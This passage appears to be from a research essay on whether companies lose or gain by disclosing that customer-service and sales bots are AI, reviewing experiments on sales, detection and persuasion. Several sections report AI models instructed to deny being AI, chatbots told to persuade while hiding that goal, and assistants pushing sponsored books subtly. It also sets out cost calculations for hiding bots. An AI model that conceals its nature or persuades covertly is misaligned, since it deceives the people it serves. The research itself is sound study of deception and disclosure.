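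The lender's calls could have triggered several of these reactions at once. Taking out a loan is a bigger decision than ordering a pizza, so doubts about the caller's knowledge matter more. An unsolicited call also relies on the customer's politeness, unlike a request the customer makes. Customers' low opinion of the disclosed bot's knowledge and empathy fits two of the explanations. But the experiment didn't vary those beliefs separately from disclosure, so it can't show how much each contributed to the fall in sales.

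## When the penalty shrinks or reverses, and whether it is fading

If people expect a machine to care less than a person, they may also expect it to judge them less. For some purchases, customers therefore prefer an agent they know is a bot. They also take some kinds of bad news better from a machine. In most other situations, disclosure still seems to carry some risk for the company, and it is unclear whether that risk is shrinking as bots improve and people get used to them.

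### Embarrassing purchases

The marketing researchers Jianna Jin, Jesse Walker and Rebecca Walker Reczek asked 386 students to imagine buying medicine from one of two online drugstores, one with human staff and one with chatbots. *When consumers would prefer a chatbot over a person* (Grabmeier, 2024) reports that 91% chose the human store for hay fever medicine, but 81% chose the chatbot store for diarrhea medicine. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less embarrassed with a chatbot because they don't think it can judge them.

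That experiment compared bots with people, but another by Jin, Walker and Reczek (2021) comes closer to measuring the effect of disclosure. They had 595 people who cared a lot about the impression their skin made use a skincare chatbot, which asked nine questions that they could skip. The researchers told some participants that they were dealing with a chatbot and others that it was a human. Those told it was a chatbot answered 7.9 questions on average, compared with 7.15 for the others, and were more likely to give an email address for a free sample.

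Grabmeier gives the email figures as 62% for the chatbot and 38% for the human. These can't be the shares of each group that gave an address, because a gap that wide among 595 people would produce a chi-squared statistic far larger than the 6.13 the researchers report. The statistic fits if 62% of the people who gave an address were in the chatbot group, which would mean that roughly 18% of that group gave one, compared with 11% of the other group. Disclosure still helped, but by much less than the difference between 62% and 38%.

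Hiding a bot can drive away customers who are buying embarrassing products. *Consumers prefer dealing with chatbots over humans when buying ‘embarrassing’ products online* (Roddel, 2025) reports that when a chatbot looks and sounds human and doesn't identify itself, people buying something like hemorrhoid cream tend to assume it is a person and may avoid it. Human-like cues can also put these customers off. In a 1,500-person experiment that the researchers described in Fast Company (2025), shoppers for diarrhea pills were most willing to ask an obviously machine-like chatbot for help, less willing to ask one with a name and a photo, and least willing to ask a human. The truck drivers, by contrast, responded more when the bot said "um".

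Most of these purchases were imaginary, and real embarrassment might be stronger or weaker. But a pharmacy that sells hemorrhoid cream through a bot seems to have little reason to hide the bot. The result may not extend to every embarrassing subject. Overdue debts are embarrassing too, yet borrowers made fewer promises to the debt-collection bot than to human callers and broke more of them. Perhaps a borrower who doesn't feel judged also feels less pressure to pay.

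### Offers worse than expected

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, found that customers respond better to a disappointing offer from an AI agent than from a person, but prefer a person when the offer is unexpectedly good. In their example, an Uber passenger's return trip costs three times as much as the outward one. Their results imply that she is more likely to accept the fare, and to use Uber again, if an AI makes the offer.

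Their explanation is that people don't see a machine as selfish or kind, so they resent it less for a bad deal and give it less credit for a good one. This would help explain why disclosure raised trust in the energy company's chatbot when it failed. It may also explain a little of the lender's loss, since a promotional loan renewal is meant to be good news.

Although these experiments compared AI agents with people, they suggest that a company could gain by disclosing selectively. It could tell customers they are dealing with a bot when it raises a price or rejects a claim, and use a person or an undisclosed bot when it offers an upgrade.

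Disclosure of this kind might not help the customer. The bot that triples a fare has no selfish motives, but the company that set its pricing rules wants to make money, and a passenger who accepts the fare more readily because a machine quoted it has overlooked this. Garvey and colleagues call this a "blind spot" and ask whether it is right to use AI to get past customers' resistance to poor offers. Disclosing the company's intent would address the problem more directly than disclosing that the agent is a machine.

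### The car platform

An AI label can also attract customers at one stage of a purchase and put them off at another. Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, ran a field experiment with 152,634 users of a car-sales platform in Asia from November 2024 to August 2025. Some users saw no summary of customer reviews. Others saw a summary that listed either a car's strengths and weaknesses or only its strengths. Each summary was unlabeled, labeled "AI-Generated" or labeled "Human Editor-Generated".

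| Summary | Label | Users | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | None | 21,153 | 1,741 | 60 |
| Balanced | None | 21,722 | 1,752 | 70 |
| Balanced | Human editor | 21,807 | 1,709 | 97 |
| Balanced | AI | 22,571 | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 21,830 | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human editor | 21,824 | 1,905 | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 21,727 | 1,768 | 87 |

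When the summary was balanced, the AI label raised dealer appointments per user by about a fifth and cut purchases by about half. When the summary covered only strengths, the label reduced appointments by about 8% and made no real difference to purchases. Choi, Ghose and colleagues say the label boosted purchases in that case, but the difference, 87 sales against 85, is too small to show that.

The experiment was large, but it led to few purchases. With 38 sales against 70, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 65%. Holtz warns that comparing this many groups gives many chances to find a striking difference, and that the contrast between appointments and purchases may depend on only a couple of the groups. He recommends analysing all the groups together. With the two kinds of summary combined, the AI-labelled versions led to 125 purchases and the unlabelled ones to 155, a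 gap that chance could just about explain.

Choi, Ghose and colleagues think shoppers believed the AI had processed a large number of reviews, so they took both the praise and the criticism more seriously. The praise brought them to the dealer, and the criticism weighed on them when they had to commit about $62,000. Both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, the label reduced sales because people trusted the AI more, whereas the pizza and energy experiments found less trust. Some of the lost sales may also have been purchases that the buyers would have regretted.

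The researchers conclude that rules requiring AI labels everywhere may backfire. A platform could most easily protect its sales under such a rule by dropping the weaknesses from its summaries, since at least as many cars sold with an AI-labelled summary of strengths as with an unlabelled balanced one. Shoppers would then know that AI had written the summary but would learn less about the car.

The human-editor label increased purchases for both kinds of summary, from 155 to 207 in total. If shoppers had already assumed that people wrote the unlabelled summaries, they would have learned nothing from the label, so either many shoppers didn't assume this, or they took the word "editor" as a sign of quality.

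All of these are content labels, and nobody in the experiment talked to a bot. A shopper who reads an AI summary can still discuss the car with a human dealer, while the lender's customers had no human agent to talk to during the call.

### Virtual influencers

A virtual influencer is a computer-generated character that promotes products on social media. Disclosing that the character is AI is closer to identity disclosure than labeling a review summary is, although viewers don't talk with the character. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers. Disclosure reduced link clicks and video views of at least three seconds, and the effect was larger for highly realistic characters.

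A separate online experiment linked the loss to violated expectations. Viewers had expected a person, and the disclosure caused negative feelings. Together with the larger effect for realistic characters, this suggests that the penalty could grow as bots become more convincing.

The study also reports that the negative effects reversed among people who had dealt with virtual influencers before. In this group, realistic characters with a disclosure got more engagement than less human-like ones. This compares two kinds of character, so it doesn't show that disclosure helped the realistic ones, or even stopped hurting them. Testing that would require comparing the same realistic character with and without disclosure among experienced viewers. These viewers may also have sought out virtual influencers because they already liked them, in which case experience didn't change their minds.

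### Have attitudes to AI improved?

The broadest evidence that resistance is fading comes from *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025). The study combined 440 experimental results from 76,142 participants on how consumers respond to AI, mostly compared with human experts. On average, people responded less favorably to AI by 0.21 standard deviations. The study's accompanying *Descriptive Statistics* shows how this gap changed. Negative figures in the table mean a less favorable response to AI.

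| Type of response | Studies from 2015–2019 | Studies from 2020 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | −0.42 | −0.12 |
| Judgments, such as of competence | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| Feelings | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| Behavior | −0.32 | −0.19 |

Doubts about AI's competence seem to have disappeared, but people still behave less favorably towards AI, and the apparent improvement in their behavior is well within the margin of error. The disclosure penalty probably has several causes. If customers buy less from a known bot because they think it is ignorant, the penalty should shrink as that belief fades, but if they simply feel free to ignore a machine, greater competence may not reduce the penalty much.

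MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a review of 163 studies that tested whether people's preferences depend on how capable they think AI is and whether they think the task calls for personal treatment. If so, as AI improves, customers who want to change an address should accept it sooner than customers who want the company to consider their particular circumstances.

The trend in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The studies end in 2023, barely a year after ChatGPT appeared, yet Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from the business school where Valenzuela teaches, says that resistance has declined especially since 2022. Researchers also studied different products and systems over the years, so the averages might have moved even if nobody changed their mind. Only 21 of the 440 results come from field settings, and these averaged −0.25, which is no better than the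 rest. Because the studies compared AI with people, the gap could close without any change in what a company loses by disclosing a bot.

### Does familiarity help?

At the lender, disclosure reduced sales less among customers who had used AI before. A similar pattern appears among software engineers who judge colleagues' AI-assisted work. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomized, for each reviewer, which pieces came with a note that the author had used AI. The note had no detectable effect on how competent reviewers thought the code's author was. Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves.

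Butler and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Gai and others at a Chinese technology company where only 41% of engineers had adopted AI. Engineers who hadn't adopted it rated AI-assisted authors 0.46 standard deviations less competent, while adopters imposed almost no penalty. But in thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI, and this effect was smaller but still present among participants who viewed technology favorably.

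None of this work tested bots. The engineers were judging a human author who remained responsible for the code, and they could read the code themselves. Some may not have noticed the note, which was part of a longer message. Adopters chose to use AI, so they may have thought well of it from the start. The lender's result has the same problem, because the company didn't decide at random which customers had used AI before.

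Familiarity could also make the penalty larger. Roddel writes that consumers are increasingly tired of customer service chatbots, and in 2026 businesses were reportedly hanging up on Meta's AI caller once they recognised it. Bots make unwanted calls cheap to place, and if people receive many more of them, they could come to assume that any call from a self-identified AI is a waste of time, however good the particular bot is.

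### A disclosed bot that matched the staff

The trial on 100 websites, which ran from May to September 2026, is the strongest recent sign that disclosed bots can sell. Among visitors who chatted, 11.26% converted with the bot and 11.20% with employees. Visitors also rated the two almost equally, at 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. The relative difference in conversion could plausibly be from 5% in the employees' favor to 6% in the bot's.

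Comparing the website results with the lender's doesn't establish that most of the penalty has gone. The lender's disclosed bot sold only about a fifth as much as its proficient workers, but the lender phoned people who hadn't asked for a call, while the website visitors were already shopping and chose to type to the bot. Tannenbaum, whose company makes the websites' bot, also recruited many of the sites through his own clients and contacts.

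More importantly, the trial did not include an undisclosed bot, so it could not measure how much disclosure reduced sales. If the maker's bot would have converted 14% of visitors without disclosure, then disclosure reduced the sites' chat sales by about a fifth, even though the bot sold as much as the staff.

Improving a bot can strengthen a company's incentive to hide that it is a bot. Suppose disclosure always cuts sales by a fifth. A weak bot might convert 10% of customers when hidden and 8% when disclosed, so the company loses two sales per hundred customers by disclosing. If the bot improves until it converts 20% when hidden, it converts 16% when disclosed. The disclosed bot now sells twice as much as before, but the company loses four sales per hundred customers by disclosing instead of two. Rising sales by disclosed bots therefore don't show that companies have less to gain by hiding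 them.

### Job applicants who chose the AI

In a field experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 67,056 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent always disclosed at the start that it was an AI, and explained that a human would make the hiring decision. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI.

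This is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of talking to machines, but it doesn't mean that 78% would prefer an AI if everything else were equal. When applicants didn't choose in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. Since they were already on the phone with the AI, choosing it may have been the quickest way to finish. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* also mentions convenience as a possible reason.

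Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* suggests that some applicants may have chosen the interviewer they thought would make them look better. Those who chose the AI had lower language and analytical test scores. Fear of being judged may also have influenced the choice. In a follow-up survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. However, only 14% of those sent the survey completed it.

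Resistance can be measured more directly in the group that had to talk to the AI, where five percent of applicants ended the interview because they were unwilling to speak to one. That is a small loss compared with the lender's, but applicants risked missing out on a job by hanging up, while a customer who hangs up on a sales call usually risks nothing. The experiment also had no group in which the AI was hidden, so it can't show whether more applicants would have stayed, or spoken more freely, if they had believed the interviewer was human.

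### What a test of fading would need

To find out whether the penalty is fading, a company would have to run the same experiment at least twice, some years apart. Each time, it would randomly assign customers to a disclosed or an undisclosed bot, use the same announcement, make the same kind of offer and count sales among everyone it contacted. Comparing the lender's 2019 result with the 2026 website trial can't answer the question, because the two differ in almost everything except that both involved a disclosed bot.

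The company should also keep the old bot in service for some customers in the later experiment. If the penalty shrank even for the old bot, customers probably became more accepting. If it shrank only for the new bot, better software would be the likelier reason. The researchers would also need to ask customers who weren't told about the bot whether they thought they were talking to a person or a bot, since the penalty would also shrink if more of them recognized the bot on their own.

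To test the effect of familiarity separately, the company could give a random half of its customers a useful service from a disclosed bot, such as a quick refund, and phone everyone a few months later with a sales offer. A smaller penalty in that half would show that good experience reduces resistance. Random assignment would avoid the weakness of the lender's comparison, in which customers who had used AI before may have differed in other ways.

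Such tests need many customers. Suppose a bot that doesn't disclose it is an AI converts 20% of calls, and disclosure cuts that to 16% in the first experiment and to 18% in the second. To have a good chance of detecting that the penalty had halved, the company would need about 12,000 customers in each of the four groups, or 48,000 in all. A separate test of the old bot in the later year would add 24,000. Large call centres can reach that many people, but where the law requires bots to identify themselves, a company can't include a group that isn't told.

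## Whether hidden bots are found out, and what discovery costs

The incentive to hide a bot depends on how likely customers are to find out and how much the company loses if they do. Researchers have often measured how well people recognise bots, but nearly always with participants who were looking for one. They have studied the losses that follow discovery much less, and mostly among people who use AI in their own work.

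### Recognising a bot in a text chat

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test with language models. Each judge spent five minutes chatting with a person and a model at the same time, then picked the one that seemed human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it had been told to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it had not, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

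Longer chats didn't help the judges. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment in which 205 new participants had fifteen minutes to chat. GPT-5 passed as the human 59% of the time. Llama 3.1, the only language model in both experiments, did so 56% of the time in each.

A company's bot might not pass as easily as the one in the test. That bot played an introverted young person who knew internet slang, and judges tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. A bank couldn't accept many of either from its bot. But the judges also knew that one of their two partners was a machine, and they spent the whole chat trying to work out which. A customer who wants a refund would pay less attention to that question.

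Other tests with a similar setup had similar results. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players facing a bot recognised it 60% of the time. In a Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers expected the model to struggle with the local language and culture, but only 47% of the judges' final verdicts were correct. The experiment had just 36 games, so the true figure could be well above or below half.

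### Recognising a bot on the phone

Voice bots have been easier to spot, at least in conversation. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers talking to nine voice systems, usually for 20 to 60 seconds, and asked 397 people to judge these and other recordings. Listeners took the systems for people in 7% to 31% of trials, depending on the system. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

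The systems followed the conversation well, but their regular rhythm, weak emphasis and lack of "um"s and audible breaths gave them away. Google added some of these missing cues to Duplex in 2018, and YunYou's filler words served the same purpose, so a company can remove part of the evidence. The systems date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. On the other hand, the researchers evened out the pauses between speakers, which would have hidden any delay that exposes a bot on a real phone line.

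Tests of the voice alone give different results. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played 300 listeners a mix of real recordings and AI clones from a collection whose clips averaged about five seconds. Listeners correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech.

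So listeners may be able to tell little from a few seconds of a voice's sound, but they can tell more from a minute of conversation. Li and colleagues also tested dialogues in which synthetic voices read a prepared script, and these passed as human more often than most of the live systems. Scripted sales calls, like those at the lender and the freight platform, may therefore be harder to recognise as automated than calls in which the bot improvises.

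Customers have few ways to get better at recognising bots. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that people may be better at detecting a clone of someone they know well, but few customers know the voice of a call-centre agent. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses but didn't improve their answers. Familiarity with AI may help more. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the people most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

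### Suspicion without proof

People now also doubt real voices more. ValidSoft's *AI Voices Are Getting Better* (2026), a blog post from a voice-security vendor, describes a study of 1,768 people by Nicolas Müller and Wei Herng Choong of the Fraunhofer institute. Participants correctly identified 64.1% of real voices, down from 72.7% in a 2021 experiment. Their accuracy on fake voices was 71.2%, about the same as the 72.9% in 2021.

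A suspicious customer is therefore often wrong. Suppose that one caller in ten is a bot and that customers judge voices as accurately as Barrington and colleagues' listeners did. Out of 1,000 calls, they will suspect 61 of the 100 bots and 293 of the 900 people, so only 17% of their suspicions will be correct. If they hang up whenever they suspect a bot, most of the calls they end will be from people, and companies that employ human callers will lose calls because other companies hide their bots.

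Listeners may also overestimate how well they can detect synthetic speech. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, 47 people tried to mark the synthetic parts of recordings. They were overconfident about their answers and detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance would predict.

Software can detect AI more reliably than people can, at least in text. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) used 557 pairs of chats from Jones and Bergen's experiments, with one chat in each pair involving a human partner and the other an AI. Human judges identified the human in 55% of pairs, while GPTZero, a commercial detector, did so in 89%. GPTZero also remained accurate when the AI was playing a character, which reduced human accuracy to 40%.

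But a reporter investigating a company usually has no matching human chat for comparison. When GPTZero classified single conversations, its accuracy fell to 77%. That is too low to prove anything from one chat, though twenty chats with the same company would make a stronger case if the detector's errors didn't all have the same cause. GPTZero also did poorly on ELIZA, a simple 1960s program, because it detects statistical patterns typical of language models. It might also miss other bots that use fixed replies, although people recognise such bots more easily.

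### Asking the bot

Customers can also try asking whether they are talking to a bot. *RealityTest* (2026), by some of the researchers behind *Disclosure by Design*, began with a survey of 503 people in the UK. About 63% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, and 90% of the experiences they described involved customer service.

The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries a series of imagined conversations and asked what they would say next to find out. They typed or spoke 3,152 replies in five languages.

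| What people did | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Asked directly whether it was an AI or a human | 30.9% |
| Asked about its life or background, such as "Are you married?" | 18.0% |
| Asked it to do something, such as join a video call | 10.7% |
| Tried a trick that works on AI models | 3.2% |
| Did not test it explicitly | 37.3% |

Everyone had instructions to find out, so the share of ordinary customers who ask is probably lower. Some of the last group misread the task and wrote that they would ask instead of writing the question. Direct questions were most common in commercial settings and less common where asking might offend a real person, as on a dating site.

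When people asked directly whether they were talking to an AI, disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% across 17 text models and from 10% to 57% across six speech models. The rate was 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 86% for its later GPT-5.1. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, so a customer who gets an evasive reply might benefit from rephrasing the question.

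Most text models in Gausen and colleagues' tests came close to 100% under plain instructions. The rates in *RealityTest* are lower, probably because it gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent.

It isn't clear whether voice bots are less truthful than text bots. *RealityTest* tested four models in both forms and found that they admitted to being AI one to ten percentage points less often in speech, but the spoken questions differed from the typed ones. Gausen and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more open in voice than in text, and their results for a model from the company Hume were mixed.

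The company's instructions matter far more. In *RealityTest*, the most open models admitted to being AI in 75% to 91% of cases when given no role, 52% to 78% when given one, and 3% to 27% when told to conceal that they were AI. In Gausen and colleagues' tests, instructions to conceal brought every text model's disclosure rate below 1.5%. Even with an added general rule to disclose when asked, the rate stayed below 25%.

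These figures allow an estimate of how often asking would expose a bot. Suppose that 5% of customers become suspicious enough to try to find out, and 31% of those ask directly. A bot that has a role but no instruction to conceal, and admits to being an AI 65% of the time when asked, would then admit it in about one call in 100. If the company has told the bot to conceal, and it admits the truth 15% of the time, the rate falls to about one in 430. With the $2,500 loss per discovery assumed earlier, even that lower rate would make disclosure more profitable than hiding if disclosure cuts sales by 13%, but not if it cuts them by 79.7%.

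The 5% figure is invented, and both studies counted only clear admissions. A customer who asks "Are you a person?" and gets a joke in reply may still guess that she is talking to a bot. Instructing a bot to deny being one also creates a new risk for the company, because a recorded call or saved chat then contains a plain lie.

### What exposure does to trust

The main evidence on the consequences of discovery comes from the thirteen experiments in Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in which people who disclosed using AI consistently lost trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total and gives the size of the drop in trust in three cases.

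| Who disclosed using AI | Who judged them | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|
| A professor, for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm, in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked the result. It also made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, or whether the audience already knew about the AI. That last result resembles the pizza experiments, where a reminder seemed to reduce trust even among customers who had recognised the bot.

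Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that people no longer think someone is doing a job in the accepted way. If readers expect a letter to be written by a person, admitting to AI help draws attention to the broken expectation. Schilke and Reimann develop the same explanation in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026).

Trust fell more when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. Schilke called such exposure "the worst possible outcome" for trust, and *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) states that "the cover-up may be worse than the crime".

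Most of these experiments, however, concerned people using AI in their own work. *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, an EGADE article by Schilke and Reimann, lists tasks including emails, application letters, tax estimates and graphic design. A customer who learns that a bot answered her call isn't judging an employee who took a shortcut. Glessmer (2025), a researcher who blogs about teaching, quotes the paper's claim that a person who discloses AI help is trusted "even less than an autonomous AI agent performing the same task". If so, the loss from disclosing a bot might be smaller than 16% to 20%.

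The loss from exposure could also be larger or smaller for a hidden bot than for other undisclosed uses of AI. A bot with a human name deceives the customer about whom she is talking to, which seems worse than failing to mention AI help with a letter. But customers may expect less candour from a company's call centre than students expect from a professor.

An experiment with a manipulative chatbot gives some reason to doubt that late discovery is always more damaging than an early warning. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), some participants used an interface that flagged the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation, while others learned of its hidden incentive only afterwards. On learning this, the second group lowered their ratings of the chatbot's advice more sharply on three of five measures, but they still rated it higher on all five than the warned group did.

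The experiment tested intent disclosure, and participants gave their final ratings in a debriefing, so it didn't measure whether they would take their business elsewhere. A company that hides a bot might still reason the same way and expect customers who find out to think no worse of it than customers it told at the start. Trust in AI in general also declined in both groups, so the harm isn't limited to the company.

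### How likely exposure has to be

Even if exposure always costs more than disclosure, honesty isn't automatically the better policy, because disclosure costs trust every time and exposure only sometimes happens. Let *D* be the trust lost by disclosing, *E* the trust lost through exposure, and *q* the chance of exposure. If hiding costs nothing until someone finds out, disclosure preserves more trust on average when

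*q* × *E* > *D*, or *q* > *D* / *E*

*D* is the fall of 16% to 20% found in the three experiments. Schilke and Reimann's result also implies that *E* is larger than *D*, but the break-even chance depends on how much larger. The losses from exposure in the first column below are invented.

| Trust lost through exposure | Break-even chance if disclosure costs 16% | If it costs 18% | If it costs 20% |
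|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| 50% | 32% | 36% | 40% |
| 100% | 16% | 18% | 20% |

The bottom row shows the lowest possible thresholds, because exposure can't destroy more than all of someone's trust. At these values of *D*, the chance of exposure must exceed 16% to 20% before disclosure preserves more trust on average. If exposure reduces trust only twice as much as disclosure does, that chance must exceed 50%. A student whose professor will probably never find out could reasonably conclude that silence protects trust better, whether or not it is ethical.

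These thresholds are much higher than the one in the earlier phone example, but they are based on only one person's opinion, and news coverage can reach all of a company's customers. If each call has a one in 50,000 chance of leading to such coverage, the chance of coverage is about 18% after 10,000 calls and about 50% after 35,000. A small firm might never reach the break-even point, while a large call centre could pass it within weeks. This calculation somewhat overstates the case for disclosure, because many customers will miss the news and the company keeps whatever it earned beforehand.

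Schilke and Reimann suggest that organisations with a compulsory disclosure policy enforce it with tools such as AI detectors. Enforcement raises *q* in the formula, but it works only if the tools are reliable, which Glessmer doubts. A detector with GPTZero's 77% accuracy on single chats would miss some hidden bots and wrongly flag some human staff as bots.

### Companies whose bots came to light

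In May 2026 an AI "real estate assistant" calling itself Daniel phoned an ABC Radio host in Brisbane shortly before a live broadcast. It didn't say at first that it was an AI, and the host took several minutes to realise, according to ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). The call became part of a public discussion about consent and transparency. It also shows how easily a hidden bot can reach the press, since a company that dials thousands of numbers will eventually ring a journalist. But the publicity doesn't show that the company lost business, and most customers can't broadcast their annoyance as a radio host can.

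The aftermath of the Duplex controversy is better documented. Google added an announcement and kept developing the technology. However, Duplex was still a demonstration in May 2018, so Google had few users to lose and could fix the problem before launch, unlike a bank that had been hiding a bot from its customers for years.

The heaviest known penalties followed a more serious deception. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues report a $6 million fine for the political consultant responsible, who also faced criminal charges, and a $1 million fine for Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls. These fines were for impersonating a president and interfering with an election, so they are weak evidence of what a shop would pay for using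 an unannounced sales bot.

Few cases are well documented, and they are a biased sample because they leave out bots that nobody recognised and customers who quietly left. A company could measure the sales it loses when customers discover a hidden bot by telling a random half of its past customers that a bot had served them and comparing how much each half bought over the following year. No company has published such a test, perhaps because running it would risk losing those sales.

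## Whether telling customers protects them

Laws that require bots to identify themselves are based on the assumption that customers can protect themselves better when they know they are dealing with a machine. Sales figures alone can't test this, so several recent experiments measured how much a bot could influence people who knew it was a bot. In one experiment using text chat, a notice identifying the bot did not change its influence, but a notice that also disclosed the bot's instructions cut that influence by about half.

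### Two notices on a political chatbot

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy, such as a flat tax rate. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to six rounds of messages with the bot. The bot had instructions to persuade them with facts and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal. It had no information about which notices each participant had seen, so it couldn't adapt to them.

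About a third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card explaining that their partner was an AI chatbot. They couldn't dismiss the card for ten seconds, and a banner then stayed on screen throughout the chat. The rest saw the same card with a warning that the bot was meant to change their opinion, along with its actual instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

| | No notice | Identity notice | Identity and intent notice |
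|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the bot's position | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Used a phrase such as "I disagree" in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Said they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |

With people's starting views taken into account, the identity notice had almost exactly zero effect, and a change of much more than two points in either direction is unlikely. Adding the intent notice reduced the shift in views by about seven points. Only 79% of the people who saw the intent notice remembered it afterwards, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate a reduction of 8.6 points among those who took it in.

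The intent notice revealed the bot's goal, its method and that it had been instructed to conceal the goal, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. People may have been reacting mainly to the secrecy. The effect might also fade if people saw such notices every day.

### Why the identity notice had no effect

Nearly all participants already knew they were talking to a bot. Of those who saw no notice, 29.5% mistakenly remembered seeing one. Most participants therefore learned nothing new from the identity notice, and the experiment can't show how it would affect people who believed they were talking to a person.

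Two other experiments come closer to testing that. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a bot argued against dubious beliefs held by 955 people. It was equally persuasive whether they were told they were talking to an AI or to an "expert". But only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, went to more trouble to make the bot seem human. They gave it a backstory as a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, added delays and spelling mistakes, and ran the experiment only during office hours. Compared with a group that chatted about the fire service, people's confidence in a Covid conspiracy theory fell by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a person and by 7.9 points, or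 43% less, when they knew it was an AI. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted their partner was human, and those people may have been the hardest to persuade.

The kind of message probably matters too. A factual argument is equally sound whoever makes it, and Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that content labels did not make written messages less persuasive. But a photograph is good evidence only if it is real. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A sales call can combine facts that don't depend on who states them, such as a loan's interest rate, with claims that are only as reliable as the caller's judgment, such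 as "this loan would suit you".

### Phone calls and sales

The political result may not apply to the lender's calls. A customer who answers the phone may not realise that the caller is a bot, so she can learn something from an announcement. She can also hang up at once, while participants in the political experiment had to complete two rounds of chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their design can't show whether a notice would stop people from engaging at all, which may be the main way disclosure protects customers on the phone. Finally, someone who moves a slider by 13 points may still be unwilling to sign a loan agreement.

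Disclosing an intent to persuade may also work differently in sales. Earlier research that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite found that such disclosure adds little when the intent is obvious. Most people know that a caller who offers a loan wants to sell it, so telling them would probably protect few of them. Disclosure should matter more when the bot seems to be a neutral adviser, such as a shopping assistant that recommends sponsored products.

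### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested such an assistant. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or an assistant running on one of five leading language models. They randomly designated as sponsored a fifth of the books each reader saw.

Some assistants only listed the sponsored books first. Others were told to persuade readers to choose them. One of these came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another was also told to be subtle. Afterwards, readers tried to identify the promoted books. The detection score below is the average share of their answers that were correct, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

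| How readers chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant that persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant that persuaded, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant that persuaded subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

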